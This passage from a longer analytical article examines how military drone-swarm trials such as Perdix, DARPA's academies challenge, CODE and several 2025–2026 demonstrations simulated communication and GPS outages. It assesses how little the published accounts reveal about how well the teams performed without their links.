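In October 2016, three F/A-18 Super Hornets released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, a Navy test site in California. The Department of Defense (2017) announced the result on January 9, the day after CBS broadcast its film of the test. The sixth-generation Perdix has a body 6.5 inches long and weighs just over 10 ounces, according to Air Force Magazine's *Perdix Program Could be DOD’s Pathfinder to Progressive Projects*.

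The jets ejected the drones from the dispensers that normally hold flares, which avoids the long queue at a ground launcher but handles the drones roughly. The Department of Defense says the test confirmed the design's reliability at Mach 0.6, minus 10 degrees Celsius and under large shocks. Its press release does not give the number of failures among the 103 drones. If none failed, the rate of failed ejections would probably be below 3% (95% confidence), but if ten failed, the best estimate would be about 10%, and a commander would want to load more drones.

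The drones message each other many times a second about where they are and what they are doing, according to Stars and Stripes, and they also transmit to command stations, according to FlightGlobal. Operators choose a "play", as a sports coach would, and the drones work out how to carry it out. The Department of Defense's release says the drones showed collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing", but gives no measurements for any of these. William Roper, who directed the Pentagon office behind the project, said that every Perdix communicates with every other and that the swarm adapts when drones join or leave. For 103 drones that would mean 10,506 one-way links, and the release doesn't report what share of messages got through.

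Adapting to a lost drone differs from adapting to lost messages, because a silent drone may still be working, as in the ridge search. A swarm could therefore pass a self-healing test every time and still do badly under jamming. Testers could compare the two cases by removing a drone in one run and silencing the same drone in another.

The release mentions neither jamming nor deliberate message loss. The Pentagon published mainly that announcement, video and a short fact sheet. The Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet* lists over 670 drones flown to date, so the China Lake drones were a small part of the program's flying. Failure counts from those flights would be better evidence of reliability than the video.

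### The academies' capture the flag

DARPA's Service Academies Swarm Challenge pitted two swarms against each other in the same airspace. Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* (2017) describes a forerunner on February 9, 2017, in which the Naval Postgraduate School flew against the Georgia Tech Research Institute in three sorties meant to compare algorithms. Student teams from the Army, Navy and Air Force academies competed in the challenge itself that April at Camp Roberts, a National Guard post in California.

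DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Live-Fly Competition Begins* (2017) describes the rules. Each team had 20 fixed-wing aircraft and 20 quadcopters and could fly up to 25 of them in each of two 30-minute rounds, inside a cube of airspace 500 meters on a side. Teams scored by hitting opponents with simulated weapons, landing on the other team's inflatable flag, and launching aircraft quickly and keeping them aloft.

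Before the event, no team had flown more than four aircraft at once, according to DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017). By the third day, 60 aircraft were flying at once, with 25 from each team competing and another five circling in reserve.

| Match (April 2017) | Team | Aircraft (fixed-wing + quadcopter) | Air-to-air hits | Flag landings | Score |
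|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23rd | Air Force | 10 + 10 | 13 | 0 | 58 |
| 23rd | Army | 15 + 5 | 6 | 1 | 30 |
| 24th | Navy | 11 + 9 | 16 | 5 | 70 |
| 24th | Army | 17 + 8 | 8 | 3 | 37 |
| 25th | Navy | 20 + 10 | 19 | 6 | 86 |
| 25th | Air Force | 18 + 12 | 18 | 4 | 81 |

Navy beat Army with five fewer aircraft, so having more aircraft did not guarantee a win. DARPA attributes the Air Force's win on the first day to how quickly it built up its swarm. Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge* (2017) reports that the institute's researchers, who had built 144 aircraft and seven launchers for the event, expected each launch to take no more than about 30 seconds. The score rewards ground crews as well as tactics, and each pair of academies met only once, so the results are weak evidence of whose software cooperated better.

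Some of the tactics involved little cooperation between aircraft. One, Greedy Shooter, sends each aircraft after the nearest enemy, so several may chase the same one. It succeeded half the time in simulation, according to Georgia Tech. Another method let the aircraft negotiate which target each would take. Kevin DeMarco, who led work on the simulator, warned that many aircraft running simple algorithms can make a swarm look more intelligent than it is. Apparent coordination can be emergent behavior, and an observer who mistakes it for teamwork will overestimate how much the swarm depends on its radios. *Zero to Swarm* (Brick, Lanham and colleagues, 2018) describes the hardware, tactics, testing and results.

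The organizers tried to give the swarms good communications. Every vehicle had information about all the others, which Georgia Tech notes would not be true in real combat. In the final, the number of aircraft pushed the network to its limits, and both teams found it harder to send commands and change tactics, according to DARPA. This congestion occurred on the same day as the largest fleets and the closest match, so nobody can tell from the scores how much it hurt either team.

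The same confusion could arise in any larger trial, including those of DARPA's later OFFSET program, which had a goal of 250 vehicles according to DVIDS, a US military news service. To separate the effects of swarm size and link quality, testers could log the message losses with 60 aircraft flying, then fly 20 aircraft twice, once on the ordinary network and once with software discarding enough messages to match those losses. If the 20 do much worse on the degraded network, poor links are at least part of the problem with 60. If they do equally well on both, crowded airspace or an overloaded operator is the more likely cause.

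## Mixing real and simulated aircraft in one trial

A test team that owns six aircraft can study a team of 20 by simulating the other 14. Simulated aircraft need no batteries, launch crew or airspace, and losing one to an enemy missile does no real damage. In *The DARPA CODE White Force Network*, Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim (2017) argue that fully testing autonomy requires exposing it to hundreds or even thousands of independent actors, which would be too expensive and dangerous with real vehicles alone. One of their examples is testing whether a drone can avoid a hang glider, which would endanger a student flying a real one.

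A live, virtual and constructive (LVC) trial combines three kinds of participants. Live participants are real vehicles. Virtual participants are simulated vehicles controlled by real people or real software, such as a pilot in a flight simulator or a ground computer running the same collaborative software as the aircraft overhead. Constructive participants are simulated along with their decisions, such as a truck that follows a script. For example, *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports that in December 2022 AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against constructive opponents. The jet physically maneuvered but could not collide with its simulated opponents.

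### From the aircraft to the simulation and back

CODE's mixed trials used the White Force Network, named after the white force, the neutral staff who run a trial. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built it by extending an earlier system for testing autonomy safely, according to the laboratory's *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success*. Computers on the ground simulate the threats, targets and extra teammates. On each aircraft, a program sits between the collaborative software and everything else, so it can change or delete any sensor reading, radio message or command.

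A real aircraft "sees" a simulated truck in five steps:

1. The aircraft radios its position and the direction of its camera to the ground station.
2. The ground simulation moves its own copy of the aircraft to that position and works out whether the camera could detect the truck, given the camera's performance and how visible the truck is.
3. If it could, the ground station sends the truck's identifier and location back over the same radio.
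4. The program on the aircraft adds the truck to the list of targets that the recognition software has found in real camera images.
5. The collaborative software reads the list and responds as it would to a real truck, perhaps by turning toward it. The turn changes the aircraft's position, and the cycle starts again.

In 2017 this insertion was still planned for CODE's next phase. By the closing trial in February 2019, the test team was activating virtual targets and threats during flights, according to DARPA.

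Simulated teammates are added in a similar way. A virtual aircraft runs the real CODE software on the ground, and the onboard program adds the virtual aircraft's messages to those that the real aircraft receives. If a simulated missile destroys a real truck, the truck still appears on camera, so the program also deletes every later detection of it.

The designers required the network to inject data more than 50 times a second so that each decision would use current information. If reports reached two aircraft with different delays, the aircraft could place one moving truck in two locations and count it twice. A radio link to the ground is too slow for this, so Scheidt and colleagues split the work between ground computers, which track hundreds of actors with simple models of motion, and an onboard program, which handles nearby events in more detail using the current direction of the aircraft's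 sensors. To save bandwidth, the ground station sends each aircraft only what could affect it. For example, if an aircraft's camera can see one kilometer, the station leaves out everything farther away.

### Simulated jamming on a real aircraft

The ground simulation calculates a jammer's reach from its power and its distance to the receiver, and the onboard program jams messages by discarding or delaying them before the collaborative software can read them. Because the jamming depends on position, a team can recover its links by flying out of range.

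Simulating a loss of GPS takes more care, because the autopilot still needs the true position to fly safely. The network therefore gives false positions only to the collaborative software, with an error that grows as it would if the aircraft were navigating by inertial sensors alone. The onboard program then corrects the software's commands for this error. Suppose an aircraft is at the start of a one-kilometer leg, but the false data place it 200 meters along. The collaborative software orders it to the end of the leg and expects an 800-meter flight. Under real jamming, the aircraft would fly 800 meters and stop 200 meters short. With true GPS, the autopilot would fly the full kilometer, and the navigation error would have no effect on the test. The program therefore subtracts the false 200 meters from the command, so the aircraft stops 200 meters short.

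CODE's Tigershark drones carried a switch that monitored the safety pilot's separate command link. If that link failed for longer than a set time, the switch disconnected the CODE equipment so that the usual recovery procedure could take over. A real loss of the link for that long would therefore end the test of the collaborative software. Another small computer passed on only permitted commands and blocked any order to destroy the aircraft.

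The network's first flight tests took place at China Lake in April and May 2017, with two competing versions of CODE. One of the biggest problems was keeping the firewalls and network ports on all the computers set correctly. Testers can easily mistake a closed port for jamming, because messages fail to arrive in both cases.

### Shrinking the threats to fit the aircraft

The Tigersharks had about one-tenth the speed and performance of the aircraft CODE was meant for, and DARPA says the network scaled the simulated threats to match. Without scaling, the slow aircraft would have had far too much time to plan.

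Suppose the intended aircraft flies at 250 meters per second toward a missile battery with a range of 50 kilometers, covering that distance in 200 seconds. A stand-in flying at 25 meters per second would take 2,000 seconds, so its team could exchange ten times as many messages before reaching the battery. Reducing the battery's range to five kilometers brings the time back to 200 seconds. The missile's speed must also be reduced tenfold, or the slow aircraft would have too little time to react to a launch.

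Some quantities don't shrink with the map. On a map a tenth of full size, a five-meter GPS error has the same effect as a 50-meter error at full size. An aircraft's turning radius is its speed squared divided by its sideways acceleration, so a stand-in with a tenth of the speed and the same sideways acceleration turns in a hundredth of the radius. That is ten times too tight for the map. A stand-in that also had a tenth of the acceleration would turn correctly.

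Real radios also work too well over the shorter distances. In the fading model described earlier, a link that loses half its messages at full distance loses only about 0.07% at a tenth of that distance. To get realistic losses, testers have to calculate the loss rate for the full-size distances and make the onboard program discard messages at that rate.

### Ten detailed drones or a hundred simple ones

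Limited computing power makes it hard to simulate a team that is both large and detailed. Northrop Grumman ran into this limit while building a swarm system for OFFSET, DARPA's program for swarms in cities. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) report in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that one machine could run about ten detailed agents, each consisting of a vehicle and its software. At that rate, a swarm of 250 would need about 25 machines. The developers sometimes wrote tactics in the field, where they couldn't count on extra computers or an internet connection.

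Each detailed agent runs nearly the same code as a real vehicle, with a game engine supplying its camera images, laser scans and position. But the vehicles are modeled as simple cubes that move without active physics, so the simulator can't show how a drone responds to a gust of wind. When the developers needed realistic flight for a new type of aircraft, they connected a separate flight simulator.

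Larger swarms use simple agents that run no robot software. The program that manages the swarm's tactics imitates how each vehicle would respond, and the simulator roughly estimates what each vehicle detects and whether it survives. One machine can run more than 100 of these agents, and can run them faster than real time.

The simple agents can imitate only the most common actions. If an operator orders something else during a run, the simulator replaces them with detailed agents without restarting, which Taranta and colleagues call "fluid fidelity." Every agent regularly sends a status message that includes its level of detail and a code for its equipment, and changing those two entries triggers the switch.

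The simulator helped the team develop tactics quickly. At the final field experiment, the team decided that drones with low batteries should land near a chosen collection point. They wrote the new tactic and checked it in simulation within two hours, then used it the same day with more than 70 real drones.

Simple agents provide much weaker evidence about the effects of lost communications. One program determines what all of them do, so a tester has to build in any difference in the information two agents have. Switching an agent from simple to detailed during a partition can also give it information its group lacks. At minute 15 of the ridge search, the aircraft have searched 18 cells, but each group has a record of only 15. If a simple agent becomes detailed then and the simulator fills its world model from the complete record, the model will include three cells missing from its group's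 record. Testers should either avoid switching during a partition or rebuild the agent's world model from the messages it would have received.

### What virtual aircraft leave out

Raytheon BBN, which built OFFSET's other large swarm, also flew real and virtual drones together. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) reports that the virtual drones neither met congestion nor caused it for the real ones. A real drone whose path was blocked had to hover while it looked for another route, draining a battery that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, whereas a virtual drone could fly straight through the crowd. A trial with 80 real and 80 virtual drones therefore has only as much congestion as the 80 real drones would have alone.

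Averages over a mixed swarm can be misleading. If real drones take 25 minutes to finish a task and virtual ones take 15, an equal mixture averages 20 minutes, which describes neither group. BBN's team assigned each task entirely to real drones or entirely to virtual ones, so Brown and Adams could separate the results afterwards. As a result, real and virtual drones never worked together on the same task.

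The simulator also treated all types of drone as handling identically in flight and draining their batteries at a constant rate. These simplifications may matter little in a study of blocked paths, but they could determine the result of a study of which drones run out of power while waiting for a lost teammate.

Virtual aircraft also make the radio network look better than it is. A team of 20 has 380 one-way links between aircraft. If six of the aircraft are real, only 30 of those links, about 8%, connect two real aircraft. The rest depend at least partly on the simulation. Messages from the 14 virtual teammates also reach the real aircraft from one ground station, whereas 14 real aircraft would transmit from different places and compete for airtime. In the academies' final, 60 real drones pushed the network to its limits, which a mostly simulated swarm might not have revealed.

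Injected targets have a similar weakness. The White Force Network adds a simulated truck after the recognition software has run, so the software cannot miss it or mistake it for a bus, and a team that handles simulated trucks perfectly may still do badly with real ones.

### Information that gets around the cut

The test network has to stay up even when the team's links are supposed to be down, because the simulation needs every aircraft's position and the aircraft need data on the simulated threats. In the 2017 CODE tests, the team's own messages and the test data traveled over the same radio, and a program simulated outages by discarding the team's messages. Any message it missed would have given the team information that it would not have had in a real outage.

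A leak can be a simple mistake, such as a message sent through a port that the filter doesn't watch. The simulated data can also leak information. In the ridge search, the two groups have to work out whether they saw one truck or two. If each simulated truck comes with an identifier that the collaborative software can read, the trial no longer tests whether they can do this. The radio may also leak information by continuing to report strong signals while the filter discards every message.

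In the outdoor drone flights described in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025), a ground control station provided the positions and velocities that the swarm's controller used. That is fine for studying how drones flock, but blocking messages between the drones would reveal little about how the swarm copes without communication if the station kept supplying each drone's position.

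To look for leaks, testers can first list every route by which data reaches the collaborative software, including the clock, the radio's status readings and the collision-avoidance system. After the partition begins, they can place a simulated truck with an unusual serial number where only the western group can detect it, then search the eastern group's logs and world models for that number. It should be absent until the groups reconnect. To check that the search itself works, testers can repeat it in a run with all links open, where it should find the number.

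The White Force Network's logs allow another check. The ground station recorded each aircraft's position relative to the active jammers, and the onboard program recorded incoming messages. A message that reached an aircraft's collaborative software while the aircraft was inside a jammer's reach points to a leak or an error in the calculated reach.

A leak can also affect behavior without leaving an obvious trace in the logs. To detect such a leak, testers can toss a coin before each run to decide which of two western cells will contain the truck, then record which cell the eastern group heads for first, before it can see into either. Without a leak, the group will pick the truck's cell about half the time. Nine or more matches in ten runs would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

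Testers can also compare the filter with a real disconnection on the ground. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real flight controllers and onboard computers to a simulated world, as *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) explains. *Task Allocation of UAVs for Monitoring Missions via Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (2025) used the same model of computer that its real drones carry and connected the computers through either a wired switch or the drones' type of mesh radio. On such a bench, testers could store the simulated threats on each computer, then run an outage once with the filter and once with the cables unplugged. If the team consistently does better with the filter, some information is probably getting through it.

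### Checking the simulation against real flights

Before relying on 14 virtual aircraft, testers need to know whether the virtual aircraft behave like the six real ones. They can repeat a live run in simulation with the same software, starting positions, orders and wind, and the message losses logged on each link. Brown and Adams, for instance, repeated one OFFSET session in 20 simulated trials. The flocking experiments used the same controller in the air and in simulation, with a flight model fitted to real trajectories. Testers should keep some flights out of the fitting so that they can check the model independently.

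The search time from one live run can be ranked with the times from 20 simulated repeats. If the simulator is accurate, the live time is equally likely to take any of the 21 places. It will be the fastest or slowest about 10% of the time by chance, so a single live run can expose only a large error. Twelve live runs, each with its own 20 repeats, are much more informative. If the live team is slowest in four of the 12 comparisons, the simulator is almost certainly too optimistic, because that would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time with an accurate simulator.

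A high correlation between live and simulated results is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between the values themselves. The correlation can be perfect even if every simulated delay is twice as long as the real one. Testers should also compare the spread of the results and their causes, such as the lengths of gaps in communication and the time the team takes to replan. The comparison has to cover each link condition that matters, because errors can cancel out under one condition and not another. For example, a simulator whose aircraft are too slow and whose radios are too good might predict the right search time at 25% message loss and the wrong one at 50%.

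Testers can check whether virtual aircraft are good substitutes for real ones by flying the same mission with and without them. For example, a team flies a mission with six real aircraft, then repeats it several times with four real and two virtual. If the four real aircraft behave differently in the mixed runs, the virtual aircraft are poor substitutes. Testers can also look for differences between simulated and real behavior during a flight. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes work with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62A that included algorithms for monitoring how closely AI pilots' performance in flight matches their performance in simulation.

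Even after a successful check, simulated and real runs should stay separate in the statistics. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) follows a strict version of this rule. Its success rates come only from simulated flights, five for each combination of AI model and mission on each type of autopilot software. Its real flights show only that the system can work, and the paper never combines the two in one rate. Runs that mix real and virtual aircraft should form a third group. For a drone team, a reasonable division of the evidence would be:

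| Conclusion | Evidence it can rest on |
|---|---|
| A tactic sends vehicles to the right places | Simple simulated agents |
| Twenty aircraft agree on a plan at a given message loss | Virtual aircraft running the flight software, with checked link models |
| A real aircraft reacts in time to a missile launch | A mixed run with correctly scaled threats |
| Large groups can launch and land without blocking each other | Real aircraft, or a simulator that models crowding and matches live runs |
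| The radios can carry the whole team's messages | Real radios in realistic positions |
| The cameras recognize trucks | Real cameras and real trucks |

### Mixed trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent military trials have put a few real aircraft into larger simulated scenarios. On December 11, 2025, the US Navy flew two BQM-177A target drones under the control of Shield AI's Hivemind software at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California. A virtual F/A-18 led the mission and ordered the drones to defend patrol areas against two simulated enemy aircraft, according to NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command. The drones responded as ordered when the simulated aircraft approached.

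The target drones stood in for future combat aircraft, which the Navy says makes early testing faster and cheaper (Southern Maryland News Net, *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*). The Navy's account doesn't describe any cut in communications. The event used only two real aircraft, so it is evidence that real drones can follow a simulated leader, but it provides little evidence about how a large team would divide its work.

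The Navy has also begun developing tactics for autonomous jets and crewed F-35s entirely in simulation. In January 2026, FlightGlobal reported that the Navy had added the autonomous jets to the Joint Simulation Environment, a network of detailed flight simulators. Using the F-35's secret systems in open air could let adversaries collect data on them, so for some tests secrecy may matter more than having a real aircraft.

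The US Air Force took the opposite approach in July 2026, when it moved real YFQ-44A combat drones from ordinary flight testing to an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that the drones flew alongside crewed aircraft and took part in simulated scenarios while operational testers collected data. Crews also practiced refueling the drones, loading them with inert missiles and relaunching them, which they could not have done with virtual aircraft.

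## Cutting the links in flight: CODE and later trials

Between April 2017 and February 2019, DARPA's CODE program repeatedly used simulated outages to cut off drones' messages and GPS in flight. DARPA published short accounts of the main trials, and the test team published a paper on its methods, but none of these gives a success rate.

### What the aircraft were supposed to do for each other

DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015) explains that the agency started the program because existing drones could barely react to changes on their own and relied on distant systems for navigation, targeting and communication, even when another aircraft nearby could have helped. In a CODE team, an aircraft with a long-range sensor could locate a target and guide a less capable one toward it. An aircraft with a good position fix could help a teammate navigate.

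Aircraft depend on their links to help each other locate a distant target. A sensor that measures direction to within one degree can place a target 20 kilometers away to within about 350 meters on either side, but it can't measure the distance. A second aircraft at the same range, with its line of sight at a right angle to the first, can supply the distance with about the same accuracy. If the second aircraft has lost GPS and is 500 meters from where its software places it, the target's estimated location can be off by another 500 meters. A teammate could correct that error only while messages get through.

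The program had three phases, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014). DARPA planned to spend $14.3 million on analysis and early design, $15 million on detailed design and first flights, and $25 million on the full mission. The first phase tested the idea in simulation and produced a list of about 20 behaviors worth developing, according to DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016). Lockheed Martin and Raytheon then led competing teams. In Phase 2, DARPA planned to fly one or two real aircraft with several simulated ones. In Phase 3, one person would command up to six real aircraft, plus more simulated ones, against "an active, unpredictable adversary."

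### China Lake, 2017

Each contractor had two main test events at China Lake in April and May 2017. They wrote a detailed test procedure for every required capability and matched the procedures to a flight schedule, according to Scheidt and colleagues. In a typical procedure, a Tigershark entered a bounded area through preset points, avoided obstacles, circled points of interest to gather information, and left by another preset route. A simulated jammer in the area interfered with the aircraft's radio or GPS.

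The Tigershark's regular crew put it at the right position, altitude and speed before each run. The contractor's operators made sure the CODE software was running properly but did not keep tuning it during the flight to improve its performance. Constant tuning would have made the results depend partly on the engineers' skill.

The simulated radio jammer blocked every message to aircraft within its reach, but those aircraft could still transmit to teammates outside it. If two of six aircraft are within reach, ten of the 30 one-way links fail, because each of the two stops hearing from the other five. The remaining four still hear from everyone, so they may keep assigning tasks to two aircraft that never receive the assignments.

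A single jammer of this kind can't produce the partition in the ridge search, where each group of three can still communicate internally, because the aircraft within its range also lose contact with one another. Testers would have to block messages between chosen pairs of aircraft. Johns Hopkins APL describes software switches at the test director's workstation for imposing outages, but doesn't say whether they could block chosen pairs.

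Scheidt and colleagues write that the test system's logs gave insight into how the performance of the two competing designs compared, but they publish no scores for either. They conclude that Phase 2 demonstrated the capabilities needed to operate effectively without communications or GPS.

The program's manager, Jean-Charles Ledé, was more cautious in DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018). He said the flights had exceeded their objectives for setting up the infrastructure and showed "promising progress" toward collaborative autonomy. His description fits the evidence better, since a trial planned around one or two real aircraft can show little about how a team of real aircraft cooperates. DARPA chose Raytheon to finish the software.

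### A run at Yuma

The next test series lasted three weeks at Yuma Proving Ground, an Army site in Arizona, with up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. DARPA reported it in November 2018, describing the main events of a mission but giving no timings.

A human commander first gave the team its objectives through CODE's interface, which was meant to let one person do this quickly. In DARPA's 2016 example, the commander circles several aircraft on the screen and says "This is Group 1", then circles part of the map and says "Group 1 search this area." The software divides the area among those aircraft and reassigns their earlier tasks to the rest of the team. Depending on rules set before the mission, it carries out the new plan immediately or waits for the commander's approval.

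The commander supervised the early part of the mission. The test system then degraded or cut communications and denied GPS, and the aircraft continued without live human direction. They searched for targets, located them and made simulated attacks. Some targets were in the plan before takeoff, and others appeared during the run. A simulated air defense network protected the targets.

With the operator link down, nobody could approve a new plan, so the rules at Yuma must have authorized some actions in advance. DARPA's account doesn't specify which ones, so it is unclear how much the aircraft decided on their own.

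### Plays instead of a fixed program

Ledé described CODE's tactics as "play-based" and said this made it relatively easy to create new ones for each mission. A play, as in team sports, is a prepared tactic with several roles. The aircraft can fill those roles according to their positions and equipment, so the same play works with different aircraft. DARPA said that before CODE, a drone that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission.

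The difference matters most when something unexpected appears. Suppose six aircraft are flying toward six known targets when a missile launcher appears halfway along the route. Aircraft on a fixed program would keep to their routes, even if one passed within range of the launcher, and none would attack it because it was not in the program. With a play for attacking air defenses, two aircraft could measure the launcher's direction from different sides, a third could attack, and the others could wait out of range. If the launcher shot down the attacker, another aircraft could take its place.

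Plays can also fail in ways that a fixed program cannot, because the aircraft have to agree on who takes each role. With their links cut, two may attack the launcher, or each may leave it to the other. A claim to a role fits in a few dozen bytes, while a photograph of the launcher could take thousands of times as much, so CODE's emphasis on low bandwidth makes sense.

To measure the benefit of plays, testers should score planned and pop-up targets separately. In a hypothetical run with ten planned targets and four pop-up targets, aircraft on fixed programs might hit nine planned targets and no pop-up targets, while a CODE team hits nine planned targets and three pop-up targets. The overall scores are 64% and 86%, but the whole difference comes from the pop-up targets, so the two methods would tie in a mission without them.

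### What DARPA reported and what it left out

The final demonstration took place at Yuma in February 2019. Six Tigersharks took off one after another and flew four runs with virtual teammates, while the test team activated simulated targets, threats and countermeasures. DARPA reported that the aircraft "successfully carried out mission objectives", even with communications offline and GPS unavailable.

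| CODE flights | Real aircraft | Virtual aircraft | Simulated denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Lake, April–May 2017 | One or two planned | Several planned | Radio or GPS, by distance from a jammer |
| Yuma, reported November 2018 | Up to 6 | Up to 24 | Both, "for extended periods" |
| Yuma, February 2019 | 6 | Up to 14 (DARPA) or 24 (APL) | Both, duration not given |

APL and DARPA disagree about the size of the team in the final demonstration. APL's figure matches the one DARPA gave for the earlier series, so one of them may have mixed up the two events. The difference affects how much of the communication was real. Links between two Tigersharks made up about 8% of all links if the team had 20 aircraft, but about 3% if it had 30.

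DARPA's accounts also omit how long each outage lasted and when in the mission it occurred. In a 40-minute run, for example, the links could fail for five minutes while the aircraft fly to the search area, or for 30 minutes covering the entire search and attack. In either case, DARPA could truthfully report that the team met its objectives with communications denied, but the second run would be a much harder test.

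The accounts don't give the share of messages lost, the number of targets found, the number of aircraft that the simulated air defenses shot down or the result of each of the four runs. Four runs can support the 47% success rate only if all four succeeded, and DARPA's general statement of success doesn't establish that.

DARPA described no comparison runs either, so readers can't tell how the same team performed with its links working, or how aircraft on fixed programs would have done against the same targets. CODE may well have had a large advantage, since its tactics should help most against pop-up targets. The published evidence shows that the software could run a mission without its operator, but it isn't enough to estimate how much the collaboration contributed.

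The 2016 plan promised an active and unpredictable adversary, but the later accounts describe threats that the testers switched on. They don't mention anyone watching the drone team and changing tactics to exploit its weaknesses.

In *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems*, APL testers D'Amico and Young (2018) expected full autonomy in the near term for the smallest class of military drones but not for the three largest classes, which include the Tigershark. People had often asked APL to "prove" that its autonomy would not break, which led the laboratory to rethink how to test autonomous systems in general. One need D'Amico and Young listed was to record both what happened in a test and why. The public accounts of CODE describe some of what happened but give very little explanation of why.

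### The software after its transfer to the Navy

DARPA handed CODE to Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) in 2019. NAVAIR's aircraft division had set up a laboratory and a store of tested algorithms, and it offered other services the software and the tools to develop it further. The White Force Network also went to NAVAIR, and APL reported several spin-offs.

In October 2020, the drone maker General Atomics installed CODE on its jet-powered Avenger, a larger aircraft than the Tigershark. The software maneuvered the jet for more than two hours without normal pilot input, according to GA-ASI (2020), the company's aeronautical branch. The engineers had added a behavior that let six aircraft search for aerial targets together, but five of the six were virtual, so the flight couldn't test communication between two real aircraft. The company's account describes a working mesh network and mentions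 no deliberate outages.

In later Avenger flights, engineers used CODE for a different purpose. According to GA-ASI, they used it with a standard message format to connect AI pilots trained by trial and error to a system that mixed real and simulated aircraft. Seapower describes a flight in which CODE connected an AI pilot to an infrared sensor that detects distant aircraft. These flights are good evidence that engineers could reuse the software on another aircraft, one of CODE's original goals, but they don't add to the evidence about teams that lose contact.

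By 2026, General Atomics was flying the Avenger with other government software as a stand-in for collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside crewed ones. In a flight that GA-ASI (2026) announced in January, the Avenger intercepted a real, crewed aircraft. A flight on February 24 demonstrated a data link through satellites in low orbit, according to GA-ASI (2026). A better link makes outages less likely, but testers still have to cut it to see how the aircraft behave without it.

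Flying with sensors silent is not a substitute for cutting the links in flight. GA-ASI's *Latest GA Autonomous Jet Demo Features Live Air-to-Air Engagement Capability* describes an Avenger flight under emission control, which limits what an aircraft's sensors transmit so that an enemy has less to detect. The jet received information from other sensors, and operators had a beyond-the-horizon control link. The aircraft had less information of its own, but the demonstration depended on the team's communications.

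### Later trials by what they cut and measured

Several trials in 2026 used more real drones than CODE did, or had soldiers operate them, but their public accounts include less information about lost links.

| Trial in 2026 | Real drones | Lost links reported | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Army swarm test bed | 8 | None | Two systems attempted battlefield tasks; no scores |
| US Army demonstration in Germany | 18 | None | A coordinated attack on a target |
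| Lockheed Martin's defensive swarm | Number not reported | Some drones, briefly | The formation kept working |
| Tashi Network and DroneVerse, India | Several teams | Claimed, without details | The team covered for a drone that left |

The British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) developed its test bed with the Army and industry. Two industry groups, led by Applied Intuition and Saab's BlueBear, supplied competing systems. Dstl says the trials let the Army judge how well each system could complete representative tasks. Soldiers have since spent eight weeks experimenting with the eight-aircraft test bed, and the Army plans further trials in 2026 and 2027.

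Dstl's account doesn't describe any deliberate outages, but a trial of this length could easily include them. Two runs a day, five days a week, would give 80 runs in eight weeks. If the Army compared both systems, each could fly the same scenarios 20 times with its links working and 20 times with them cut. If a system succeeded in all 20 runs under one condition, that would support a success rate of at least 86% for that condition, a far higher rate than CODE's four runs could support.

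The US Army's demonstration took place on November 12, 2026, at the Grafenwöhr training area. Portal Obronny's *Wyrzutnia roju dronów na bezzałogowej platormie. U.S. Army zaprezentowała R3NEGADE* reports that an uncrewed ground vehicle launched 18 drones one after another, which attacked autonomously with explosives. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes the event as part of the Army's evaluation of options for future formations.

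GSMinfo's *Армія США показала робота, який виїжджає з контейнера й запускає рій* points out that the Army did not explain whether the drones cooperated or flew preplanned tasks. The Army also released no data on jamming or moving targets. Against a fixed target, 18 drones on separately timed routes could look as coordinated as 18 that exchange messages. Testers could distinguish the two cases by assigning several targets and, after launch, removing the drone assigned to one of them. A cooperating team should send another drone to that target. Repeating the run with the links cut would show how much of that ability the team loses.

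Thales, a French defense company, has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let one operator control a group of collaborating drones, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. With a single operator, one failed control link can cut off the whole group from human direction. A flight that breaks this link mid-task would therefore be more informative than one that only shows how few people the system needs.

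At an exercise in September, Lockheed Martin's defensive drones formed a three-dimensional barrier against an attacking swarm and adjusted their positions as the attackers changed course. According to Mediafax's *Noul război*, the company said that some defenders temporarily lost their connection but the formation kept working. This is directly relevant, but how much it shows depends on how long the outages lasted and what the attackers did during them. A drone that loses contact for two seconds while the attackers fly straight needs no new information. If the attackers turn during a 30-second outage, the same drone may leave a hole in the barrier. A useful measurement would be the largest gap between defenders during each outage, compared with the largest gap when all the links worked.

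The two companies behind the Indian trial also claim that their drones can continue when some lose connectivity. In the detailed example in Business Standard's *India tests edge-native drone swarms that adapt, decide and act*, a drone returned to base because of a low battery rather than a lost connection, and the others took over its part of the search. In the trial's other scenario, the drones requested human approval for the attack, so the operator link must have worked at that point.

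The Indian test area was also small enough to make accidental link loss less likely. It covered 20,000 square meters, the area of a 100-by-200-meter rectangle, whose opposite corners are about 224 meters apart. Most drone radios should work over that distance in the open, so the testers would probably have had to block messages deliberately to find out whether the drones could operate without them.

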